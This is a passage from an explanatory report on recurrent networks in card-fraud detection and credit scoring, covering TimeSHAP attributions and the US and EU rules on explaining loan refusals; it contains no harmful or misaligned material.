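- prediction: P(fraud) = classifier(sᵢ, xᵢ)

The classifier receives x directly as well as through the state, so the state only needs to keep what might matter for later payments.

Feedzai's GRU can update its state before predicting, whereas Facebook's has to wait for a session to end. This is possible because Feedzai's x contains only what the system knows at the time of payment, such as the amount, the merchant, the country and the time since the card's previous transaction. Branco and colleagues include the time gap because ten identical payments are more suspicious within ten seconds than over ten days.

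Some transactions update the hidden state even though the model never has to score them. For example, a bank may want scores only for online purchases, but a run of cash withdrawals just before one can be a warning sign. During training, the network therefore processes the withdrawals but learns only from its errors on the purchases.

Branco and colleagues compared the GRU with LightGBM, an implementation of gradient-boosted trees. Feedzai's experts had prepared the LightGBM models for production and given each about 100 profiles. A profile can cover more than one card, for example by counting the different cards used at a terminal in the last hour. The GRU received no profiles. The data came from two large European financial institutions, and the last month of each dataset was the test period.

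| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Cards | 76 million | 65 million |
| Type of payment | card not present (such as online) | card present and not present |
| GRU state per card | 128 + 64 numbers | 64 numbers |
| Best history length in training | 150 transactions | 400 transactions |
| Basis for comparison | 15% precision | 5,000 card alerts a day |
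| Recall, GRU minus LightGBM | +9.7 points | +3.2 points |
| Share of fraudulent money caught | +1.54 points | +2.4 points |
| Extra fraudulent money caught | about €1 million | about €8 million |
| False-positive rate | +0.34 points | not reported |

The GRU did better on every measure except the false-positive rate on dataset A, which was slightly higher because the client set the comparison at 15% precision. At that precision, each detected fraud comes with 5.7 false alarms (85 / 15), so a model that detects more fraud must also raise more false alarms.

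For privacy reasons, Branco and colleagues give only the differences between the models' results. We can't tell whether recall on dataset A rose from 20% to 30% or from 80% to 90%. They also don't report results for LightGBM without profiles, so we can't calculate what share of the gap the profiles had already closed.

A fraud model must respond while the customer waits. Depending on the client, Feedzai allows at most 200 milliseconds at the 99.999th percentile, so only one transaction in 100,000 may take longer. In a day-long test at 500 transactions per second, the GRU system took 4.06 milliseconds on average, compared with 2 to 3 milliseconds for a typical Feedzai setup. At the 99.999th percentile it took about 127 milliseconds, and Branco and colleagues report that at such extremes it was faster than some of their usual setups, whose slowest responses come mainly from computing profiles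 or fetching them from other systems. Avoiding stored counts saved resources at Facebook, and avoiding profiles similarly saves time here, but only in the rare slowest cases.

### Would card profiles still help the network?

Branco and colleagues did not test the GRU with profiles added, but they propose it as a next step. They want to know which types of profile would improve the GRU most, because this would indicate what information a recurrent network can extract by itself.

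Such an experiment would be an indirect way to study the hidden state. If adding a profile improves the GRU, the state probably lacks that information or holds it in a form the classifier can't use. If the profile makes no difference, the state may already contain the information, or the information may be useless for detecting fraud. Adding the same profile to the trees would help distinguish these explanations, since a useless profile shouldn't improve the trees either.

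Profiles that combine several cards are obvious candidates to add to the GRU. Each hidden state covers a single card, so it can't reflect a sudden rise in the number of cards used at one terminal, however well the network has learned. The GRU outperformed LightGBM without this information, so adding it might increase the lead.

Earlier experiments at the payment company Worldline suggest that the gain from profiles can be large. Jurgovsky (2019), in *Context-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*, presents a study that Jurgovsky and colleagues first published in 2018. They compared an LSTM with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The LSTM read a card holder's last five or ten transactions, while the forest received only the latest one. Jurgovsky and colleagues trained both models with three sets of inputs. The table gives the PR-AUC, averaged over 24 test days, with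 sequences of ten transactions:

| Payments | Inputs | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | raw transaction data | 0.135 | 0.229 |
| In shops | plus time since last transaction | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| In shops | plus aggregation features | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| Online | raw transaction data | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| Online | plus time since last transaction | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| Online | plus aggregation features | 0.404 | 0.402 |

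For payments in shops, the LSTM had a clear lead on raw data. Aggregation features closed 114% of that gap, calculated as (0.242 − 0.135) / (0.229 − 0.135), and the time since the last transaction closed 39% by itself. For online payments, the LSTM had no lead. Aggregation features more than doubled both models' scores there, so the LSTM had evidently failed to learn information that simple counts and sums provide.

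The LSTM may have failed partly because ten transactions are too few. If a criminal makes 30 purchases in a day, a 24-hour count includes them all, but the LSTM reads only the last ten. Matching past purchases to the current one may also have been difficult. An engineer can count past purchases made in the same country as the current one. A recurrent network must build its state before the current purchase arrives, so it would need a separate tally for every country to provide the same count.

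The models had similar scores but often caught different frauds. Jurgovsky set each model's threshold to catch 20% of frauds, then calculated the overlap for each pair of models (the number of frauds caught by both, divided by the number caught by at least one). For payments in shops, the average overlap between a forest and an LSTM was 25.2%, compared with 50.8% between two forests. If each model catches 470 frauds, an overlap of 25.2% means that both catch about 189 of the same ones. Jurgovsky concludes that the LSTM's states contain different information from the aggregation features.

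These results are compatible with Feedzai's. On dataset A, which also contains only card-not-present payments, Branco and colleagues' GRU outperformed trees with about 100 profiles, but it was trained on much longer histories and far more data than Jurgovsky's network. Jurgovsky's network benefited from profiles, and a GRU that outperforms trees with profiles could benefit from them too.

Readable features can also come from an automatic search. In a later experiment, Jurgovsky searched through many possible aggregation features and found several sets that performed as well as the hand-built ones but looked very different. Analysts should therefore be careful about treating one successful set of profiles as the explanation of fraud, and the same caution applies to the coordinates of a hidden state.

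Sequence models can also supply features to simpler models. In *Multiple perspectives HMM-based feature engineering for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas and Caelen (2019) trained eight hidden Markov models, which assume that a sequence moves between a small number of unobserved states. Each model used either amounts or time gaps, from either a card holder's or a terminal's history, either with or without fraud. For each transaction, they gave the random forest eight likelihoods, which measure how well the transaction fits each type of history. They report that this raised PR-AUC by 15% over the best existing feature engineering. A likelihood is harder to check than a count, but an analyst could still understand an explanation such as "these amounts are unusual for a genuine card holder".

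### Shapley values for two events

None of these comparisons can explain a particular alert. For that, analysts often use Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it.

Suppose a client changes their password and then makes a large transfer, and the model gives the account a fraud score of 0.85. To find out how much each event contributed, we replace one or both with a neutral event and run the model again. Imagine that it produces these scores:

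| Events kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 |
| password change only | 0.15 |
| transfer only | 0.25 |
| both | 0.85 |

If we add the password change first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.15, a gain of 0.10. If we add it after the transfer, the gain is 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.35. The transfer raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the actual score and the neutral score.

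"First" and "second" here refer only to the order in which we restore the events in the calculation. The events stay in their original places in the history.

With more events, the calculation averages over every possible order of restoring them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) gives the general formula, in which n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that doesn't include input i, and f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present:

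φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four conditions. The contributions must add up to the score minus the neutral score. Two inputs that always have the same effect must receive equal contributions, and an input that never has an effect must receive zero. If one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each input's contribution to that score must be the sum of its contributions to the other two.

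These conditions are reasonable, but they involve a choice about how to treat interactions. In the example, the password change alone adds 0.10 and the transfer alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.50 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them, giving final values of 0.35 and 0.45. These values don't show that the combination was decisive, which an analyst might prefer to know.

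### From one event to the whole history

The number of combinations doubles with each added event, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. A common alternative, KernelSHAP, evaluates a random sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the scores. The linear model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. But KernelSHAP explains a single set of inputs, while a recurrent network's score also depends on earlier inputs.

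*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple ways to apply KernelSHAP to a recurrent network and explains why neither is enough. One is to keep the hidden state fixed and change only the current event. In the example, the hidden state would already reflect the password change, and replacing the transfer would lower the score from 0.85 to 0.15. The transfer would receive credit for the full 0.70 difference, and the password change none.

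The other option is to treat the hidden state as one additional input and replace it as a block. The past would then receive some credit, but only as a single number. If the client had 285 earlier events, the analyst would learn that the history mattered but not that a password change was the important event.

TimeSHAP changes the original events and runs the network on the entire altered history. The history can be laid out as a table with one column per event and one row per feature. To measure an event's contribution, TimeSHAP replaces its column with the average feature values from the training data. To measure a feature's contribution, it replaces that feature's row in the same way. The method needs only the model's inputs and scores, so it works with any recurrent network.

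Long histories still have too many combinations, so TimeSHAP groups old events together. It first divides the history into the latest event and everything before it, and calculates the Shapley value of each part. This takes only four runs. It then moves the dividing line back one event at a time until the older part contributes less than a chosen threshold. From then on, all events in the older part count as one. Bento and colleagues tested this on 1,000 histories that the model had flagged as fraudulent, using a threshold of 0.025:

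| | Full history | After grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 14 |
| Mean number of events | 182.1 | 32.9 |
| Longest history | 2,187 | 1,130 |
| Histories short enough for exact values | 10% | 58.3% |
| Relative standard deviation between runs | 1.71 | 0.98 |

The median flagged history shrinks to 10% of its original length, which is the figure given in the paper's summary. The mean is higher, at 18%, because some histories remain long.

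TimeSHAP can also estimate the contribution of one feature of one event, such as the amount of the latest transfer. A history with 60 events and 10 features has 600 of these cells, too many to test in every combination. TimeSHAP therefore finds the most important events and features first, and examines individually only the cells where they meet. It groups the remaining cells of each important event, the remaining cells of each important feature, the old events, and all other cells. With two important events and three important features, this makes 13 groups: six single cells, two for the rest of the important events, three for the rest of the important features, one for the old events and one for all other cells. These groups have 8,192 combinations, few enough to test them all.

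### What TimeSHAP found in an account takeover model

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a GRU that detects account takeover, in which a criminal gains access to someone's bank account. The data contained about 20 million events. Around 70% were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were enrolments, which include password changes and logins from new devices. On the test data, the model detected 79.9% of frauds with a false-positive rate of 0.89%.

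On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. Most of that 59% came from the four events just before the latest one. Beyond the fifth event, the average contribution was close to zero, although in many histories single events up to 20 steps back had a large effect. An explanation that kept the hidden state fixed would have attributed the whole score to the latest event.

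One account had 286 events and a score of 0.84. TimeSHAP grouped the oldest 277 and found these contributions for the last five:

| Event | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.48 |
| Login | 0.049 |
| Transaction | 0.089 |
| Transaction | 0.24 |
| Transaction being scored | 0.001 |

Enrolment, login and transaction are a familiar sequence in stolen accounts. The criminal changes the settings, logs in and moves money. The final transaction added almost nothing to the score because the earlier events had already raised it. An analyst who looked only at that transaction would find little wrong with it.

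For this account, TimeSHAP gives an analyst something to check by asking the client whether they changed their password or registered a new phone, and the answer may settle the case. Fok and Weld stress the importance of verification in their review of experiments, which suggests that this could be useful. However, Bento and colleagues did not test whether analysts made faster or better decisions with TimeSHAP.

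For another account, with a score of 0.57, TimeSHAP attributed 0.21 to a single cell, the unusually high amount of the latest transaction. It also highlighted an IP address that seemed ordinary because it appeared often in the data. Investigation showed that the address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which fraud experts consider suspicious.

TimeSHAP also revealed two useless features. Both had a contribution of zero in every history, and the raw data showed that their values never changed. An engineer could have found this without TimeSHAP, but might not have thought to look.

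The client's age had a surprisingly high average contribution of 0.090, about the same as the type of event (0.092). Only the type of transaction was clearly higher, at 0.29. Bento and colleagues suspected that the model might treat older clients unfairly, and a later audit found that it produced more false positives for them. The researchers don't report how large the difference was.

A high attribution to age alone would not have shown this. Older people are more often victims of fraud, so a model can use age to improve its predictions without making more mistakes for one group. The bank could also have found the problem without any explanation method, by comparing false-positive rates between age groups. TimeSHAP was useful because it indicated which comparison to make, and it could do so because age is a readable input. If the model had inferred age from spending habits and stored it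 in the hidden state, TimeSHAP would have attributed the score to the purchases, and age would not have appeared in the list.

### What event attributions leave out

TimeSHAP identifies the events that influenced a score but doesn't show what the hidden state stores about them. After the enrolment in the first account, the state might contain "settings changed recently", "new device", "unfamiliar location" or an unnamed mixture of these. TimeSHAP can't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't examine the state. Like the two decayed-count models in the first section, networks that store different things can receive identical event attributions, so the attributions alone aren't enough to turn a hidden state into new profiles.

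Event attributions can still suggest features to build. If enrolments followed by transactions often receive high values, an engineer could add the time since the last enrolment to a tree model and measure how much of the gap it closes. Bento and colleagues did not try this, and fraud experts already knew the pattern they found well. Finding a known pattern makes the explanations more believable, but a method that only confirmed what experts expected would do little to help engineers design features.

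Replacing events with averages can produce unrealistic histories. Each event is a login, a transaction or an enrolment, and there is no natural average of the three. Average time gaps can also distort the sequence. If a card is used for nine payments within an hour and the average gap between payments is three days, replacing the fifth payment with an average one produces two short bursts three days apart. The training data may contain no such history, so the model's score for it may be a poor guide to how the model uses real ones.

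*Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (2022) makes the related objection that KernelSHAP assumes features are independent, whereas neighbouring values in a time series tend to be correlated. *DynSHAP* (2026) likewise warns that the usual sampling methods can generate unrealistic data.

The choice of replacement also changes the contributions. In the two-event example, suppose we replace the password change with an ordinary login instead of an average event, and the score for the transfer alone falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The contributions are then 0.40 each, instead of 0.35 and 0.45, although the client's history and the model are the same.

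More realistic replacements would avoid impossible histories, but if the replacement for one event depends on the others, an event that the model does not use can receive credit just because it tends to occur with one that the model does use. An engineer who wants to know what the model responds to may therefore prefer unrealistic replacements, while an analyst who wants to know what is suspicious about a client may prefer realistic ones.

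The results also vary between runs because TimeSHAP samples combinations at random. With the recommended threshold, the relative standard deviation over ten runs was 0.98, so a typical attribution varied by about as much as its size. Very small attributions inflate this figure, since a tiny change is large relative to a value near zero. But an analyst should still repeat the calculation before relying on the ranking of two events with similar attributions.

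Grouping old events could also hide important effects. If one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their combined contribution may be close to zero, and TimeSHAP would group them as unimportant. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) notes that TimeSHAP assumes recurrent networks rely mainly on recent events. But TimeSHAP checks this assumption for each history and keeps more events separate when the older part has a clear effect. One history still had 1,130 events after grouping.

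### Newer methods and current practice

Several newer methods change the units that receive credit. WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time points into windows. According to *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), both WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP divide the history only by time, although a pattern often involves several variables at once. Its method instead uses groups of variables over parts of the history. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) divides the log of a business process according to which activities directly follow each other. A similar approach in fraud detection might treat an enrolment, a login and a transaction as one unit, which would show an analyst the pattern instead of three separate numbers. *C-SHAP* explains predictions through higher-level concepts.

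Other methods extend Shapley values to different kinds of model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapted TimeSHAP to a hospital GRU that makes a new prediction at every time step from irregular records. For transformers, which weigh parts of a sequence against each other, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) removes inputs by changing those weights. This avoids random sampling and is several orders of magnitude faster than a standard method, but it wouldn't work for a GRU, which lacks these weights. All of these methods explain a prediction through its inputs, so they don't describe the hidden state.

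Different explanation methods can also rank the same network's features differently. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) applied two Shapley-based explainers to a fraud LSTM, and the correlation between their feature rankings was only 0.49. The study also compared the LSTM's ranking with that of XGBoost, another implementation of gradient-boosted trees, and found no significant correlation. This is consistent with Jurgovsky's finding that recurrent networks and tree models catch different frauds. But part of the difference may come from the explainers, since their rankings differ even for a single model.

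Tree models were still the usual choice at Feedzai in 2020, even as Branco and colleagues published better results with a GRU. A year later, Bento and colleagues wrote that financial institutions and regulators were hesitant about recurrent networks because the networks were opaque. There is little public evidence of what individual banks used in 2025 and 2026. The best indication is *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), which describes TreeSHAP as close to the default method for explaining fraud models built with XGBoost. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for tree models in a practical amount of time, so its results don't vary randomly as TimeSHAP's do.

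However, exact Shapley values don't make a profile-based model easy to explain. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* notes that correlated features can distort Shapley values, and profile features often overlap. If a card is used for nine purchases in an hour after a week with none, its counts for the last hour, day and week are all nine. The trees may use all three counts, in which case TreeSHAP divides the credit among them and each seems less important than the burst was. An analyst can recognise the burst by looking at the three counts together. The problem is more serious when a company must list only the main reasons for a decision, as lenders often must when they refuse credit.

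## Credit decisions: the reasons lenders must give

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must give its main reasons. In the European Union, the applicant can ask how an automated system reached the decision. So lenders, unlike Facebook or Feedzai, can't decide for themselves whether anyone needs an explanation. Neither legal system requires a readable model, but lenders can comply with both more easily if the model's inputs have names.

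### A GRU that scores loan applicants

*E.T.-RNN* (Babaev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2019) describes a GRU that predicts whether an applicant for a consumer loan will default within a year. It reads up to 800 of the applicant's latest card transactions. The 12 inputs for each transaction include the amount, the country, the type of merchant, the hour, the bank branch that issued the card and the number of days since the previous transaction. A linear function converts the final hidden state into a risk score.

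The data came from a large European bank and covered about 740,000 clients and 200 million transactions. For comparison, Babaev and colleagues gave two other models hand-built aggregation features, such as average spending on hotels. They tested all three on applications from a separate four-month period:

| Model | Inputs | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 400 aggregation features | 0.78 |
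| LightGBM | about 7,000 aggregation features | 0.81 |
| GRU (average of six networks) | 12 inputs per transaction | 0.83 |

LightGBM closes 60% of the gap between logistic regression and the GRU. Some of that gain may come from the more flexible model rather than from the extra features.

Much of the GRU's lead over LightGBM seems to come from averaging. A single network scored 0.8155, only about half a point above LightGBM. Babaev and colleagues then averaged six networks, each trained with a different sample of clients who had repaid, but they don't report doing the same with LightGBM. LightGBM also outperformed the GRU when there was less training data.

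The bank used the GRU's scores for a month to decide on tens of thousands of applications, and Babaev and colleagues estimated the potential gain at millions of dollars a year. They acknowledged the lack of interpretability, but pointed out that gradient-boosted trees have the same problem and expected better explanation methods to make it less important. They are right about the trees, because even if each of LightGBM's 7,000 features is readable, nobody can follow how thousands of them combine into a score.

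Banks have since begun to train transformers on transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a model at Nubank that combines a learned embedding with hand-built features. In one market, it raised the area under the ROC curve for default prediction by a relative 1.25%, enough to raise a score of 0.80 to 0.81. According to the paper, most production systems still compress transactions into hand-built features and use models such as gradient-boosted trees.

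Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues at Revolut trained transformers to fill in hidden parts of banking records (*PRAGMA*, 2026). A simple linear model can then use the resulting embeddings for credit scoring. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on lending to businesses, reports that PRAGMA's training data contained 24 billion events from 26 million users. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) presents a similar model for payments and describes recurrent networks as common in earlier transaction models.

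These embeddings are no easier to interpret than a GRU's hidden state. Nubank's design keeps some named features, but they can't fully explain a refusal that comes mostly from the embedding.

### What US lenders must tell an applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal standards or a failed credit score isn't enough.

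The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

The lender must name the main factors correctly but doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the connection with repayment is unclear.

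*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but said lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these explanations. The law firm Cooley noted in *CFPB warns complex consumer credit decision models may violate ECOA* (2022) that the circular gave no guidance on how to comply.

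Circular 2023-03, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024), addressed the sample list of reasons that many lenders copy into their notices. As DSNews reported, lenders can't assume that the list covers every case. The CFPB gave the example of a lender that reduces someone's credit limit because of their spending. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would need to describe the specific behaviour. That requirement would have been important for models like E.T.-RNN, which use only transactions.

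The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. But the Act, Regulation B and the commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, whatever model the lender uses. The withdrawal mainly leaves lenders with less guidance on how specific to be and how to check a post-hoc explanation.

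### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed, for instance because it is necessary for a contract, the person affected can usually ask for human review and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

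In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this information must include. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the refusal was especially puzzling because CK's credit score was good.

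The explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it can keep the algorithm secret, as the title of *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* indicates. If it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

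The CJEU also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, so a lender couldn't comply by sending an applicant the GRU's weights. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how much different personal data would have changed the result, which a lender can do without knowing what any hidden unit means.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The company using the system must provide the explanation. The right covers certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it can help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. But it applies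 only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR will limit its practical impact.

It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act generally started to apply on August 2, 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

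However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amendment also exempts most systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 probably can't yet rely on Article 86, although a court might interpret the dates differently. It is also unclear whether retraining a GRU would count as a significant design change.

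The GDPR rights apply in the meantime. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but those changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### One refusal under two models

Suppose someone applies for a loan after making 11 cash withdrawals in the past 30 days. The lender uses a scorecard, a simple model that gives points for each aggregation feature and approves applicants with at least 140 points. This applicant has 110:

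| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash withdrawals, last 30 days | 10 | 32 | 36 |
| Months since first card | 20 | 28 | 50 |
| Days with a card payment, last 90 days | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Average monthly spending, last 6 months | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| Total | 110 | 142 | 175 |

The CFPB commentary accepts two ways of selecting reasons from such a table, and here they give different main reasons, even though anyone can read the model. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below those who narrowly passed. Cash withdrawals then come first, with a shortfall of 22 points, followed by months since first card, with 8. Or the lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, which puts months since first card first, with a shortfall of 30 points, and cash withdrawals second, with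 26.

The lender can also tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. If two or fewer withdrawals earn 40 points, the applicant would have reached 140 points and passed with two withdrawals. This explanation would fit the CJEU's suggestion, and the applicant could check the number of withdrawals against a bank statement.

Explaining decisions from gradient-boosted trees on the same kind of features takes more care, because TreeSHAP can split a contribution among overlapping counts, as in the fraud example. If withdrawal counts for the last 7, 30 and 90 days receive 0.08 each and months since first card receives 0.10, the card's age appears to be the main reason, although the withdrawals together contributed more than twice as much. The lender can avoid this by adding up the values for overlapping features before ranking the reasons.

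A lender that uses a GRU like E.T.-RNN could treat the hidden units as the factors of a scorecard, because the model's last step is linear. It could then compare each unit's contribution with the average, and might find that unit 57 was furthest below. This would accurately describe the final calculation, but the applicant would learn nothing from it, whereas "age of automobile" at least refers to something an applicant can recognise.

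The lender could instead attribute the score to past transactions, as TimeSHAP does in fraud detection. But a list of single withdrawals would be a poor set of reasons, because what matters may be the pattern they form together. To find the pattern, the lender can change the history and run the GRU again. Suppose it refuses applicants with a risk score above 0.20, and eight of the 11 withdrawals took place after midnight:

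| History given to the GRU | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.26 | refuse |
| Without any one withdrawal | 0.25 or more | refuse |
| Without all 11 withdrawals | 0.18 | approve |
| With all 11 withdrawals at midday | 0.19 | approve |

The third row suggests that cash withdrawals were the reason. The fourth shows that this reason would be misleading, because the GRU would have approved someone who made the same withdrawals at midday. "Cash withdrawals at night" would be more accurate. The last test changes only the hour of each withdrawal, so it avoids much of the distortion that comes from replacing events with averages.

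Even the word "recent" could be wrong. Babaev and colleagues note that their model is insensitive to moving an applicant's entire history back by a month. It receives the time between transactions, but not the time between the last transaction and the loan application. Someone who made 11 withdrawals last week could therefore get much the same score as someone who made them six months ago and then stopped using the card. A count of withdrawals over the last 30 days would distinguish them.

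The third option is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the GRU. If its inputs include the number of withdrawals but not their timing, it can't give the right reason in this case, however closely its scores match the GRU's. High overall agreement can also hide frequent errors on refusals. Suppose the GRU refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applications and the surrogate makes the same decision in 95% of cases. If 400 of the 500 disagreements are applications the GRU refused, the surrogate would have approved 40% of the people whose refusals it is supposed to explain. A lender should therefore test a surrogate on refusals, especially those near the threshold, and check that its reasons pass tests like the one with the midday withdrawals.

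### Should lenders have to use readable models?

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that post-hoc explanations are the wrong solution. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the lender could use the explanation as its model. Otherwise, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and an applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features.

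Credit scoring provides some support for the second claim. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, describe a competition to explain black-box models of loan repayment. Their team entered a readable model instead and found it as accurate as the black boxes. But the competition data had already been summarised as 23 features per applicant, so the result doesn't show that a readable model can match a network trained on the transactions themselves.

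In E.T.-RNN, a harder test, the most readable model scored 0.78 and the GRU scored 0.83. If that gap is real, requiring readable models would also hurt some applicants, because the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid. Babaev and colleagues add that transactions let a bank assess people with no credit history. However, they don't report trying to improve logistic regression with patterns found by the GRU. In the example above, the lender could add a count of withdrawals after midnight to its scorecard and measure how much that narrows the gap. Without such experiments, it is hard to know whether the bank needed an opaque model.

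Defenders of post-hoc explanations can also reply that Rudin's first argument applies best to surrogates, which approximate the model. Running the original model on an altered history involves no approximation, since the GRU itself would have approved the applicant with midday withdrawals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people explanations of this form. But many changes could reverse a refusal, and a lender might report the least embarrassing one. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons, so finding one change that works isn't enough.

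Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, reject a general requirement for simple models on different grounds, showing that it can be inefficient when accurate predictions require complexity. In their study of consumer lending, complex models did better than fully transparent ones if regulators checked them with tools designed for a specific concern, such as racial disparities. This is a good argument for targeted audits, but they analyze what a regulator needs to know, and an applicant may still need a reason for a particular refusal.

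US and EU law currently allow either approach. The CFPB commentary doesn't prescribe a single method for selecting reasons, and the CJEU doesn't require companies to disclose their algorithms. A lender with a GRU can probably comply if it tests its reasons on the actual model, as in the midnight example. That takes more work than reading a scorecard, and the lender would have to repeat the checks after retraining. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a gain as small as a single E.T.-RNN's over LightGBM.

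### Readable reasons can still be bad ones

"Cash withdrawals at night" may accurately describe why the GRU refused the loan, but refusing loans for that reason could penalise people who work night shifts. Disclosing the reason also gives applicants an easy way to improve their score without becoming more likely to repay. Babaev and colleagues count it as an advantage that transaction data are hard to forge, but once refusal notices mention night-time withdrawals, applicants can withdraw cash during the day instead.

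Readable features can also be proxies for protected traits. An aggregation feature such as "payments to religious organisations, last 12 months" would be readable and an obvious proxy for religion. A model that doesn't use demographic data can still discriminate between demographic groups, although Babaev and colleagues cite the absence of such data as the reason theirs can't. The branch that issued a card may indicate where the client lives, and therefore something about their ethnicity, while the types of merchant they visit may reveal their sex, age or religion.

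Such a proxy is easier to notice when features are readable, because a reviewer can question a branch code on a scorecard. But this helps little if the list has 7,000 features and nobody reviews it. For either model, it is more reliable to compare approval rates and errors between groups, as with the older clients in Feedzai's study.

That comparison requires data on the groups. Regulation B generally prevents US lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many must estimate these traits or do without the data. In the EU, the 2026 amendment lets companies process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the provision for systems outside the high-risk category does not require companies to look for bias.

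## Intensive-care records: an LSTM against 1,040 engineered features

In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) compared an LSTM that read hourly hospital measurements with simpler models that used up to 1,040 engineered features. They found that the LSTM predicted best, and questioned whether a linear model with so many features was still easier to interpret. The bank's 7,000 hand-built features raise the same doubt.

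### Thirteen variables and 128 diagnoses

The data cover 10,401 stays of at least 12 hours in the paediatric intensive-care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Staff recorded 13 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose, blood pH and urine output. Each model uses data from a whole stay to estimate the probability of each of 128 diagnoses, such as septic shock or acute renal failure. Patients have 2.24 diagnoses on average.

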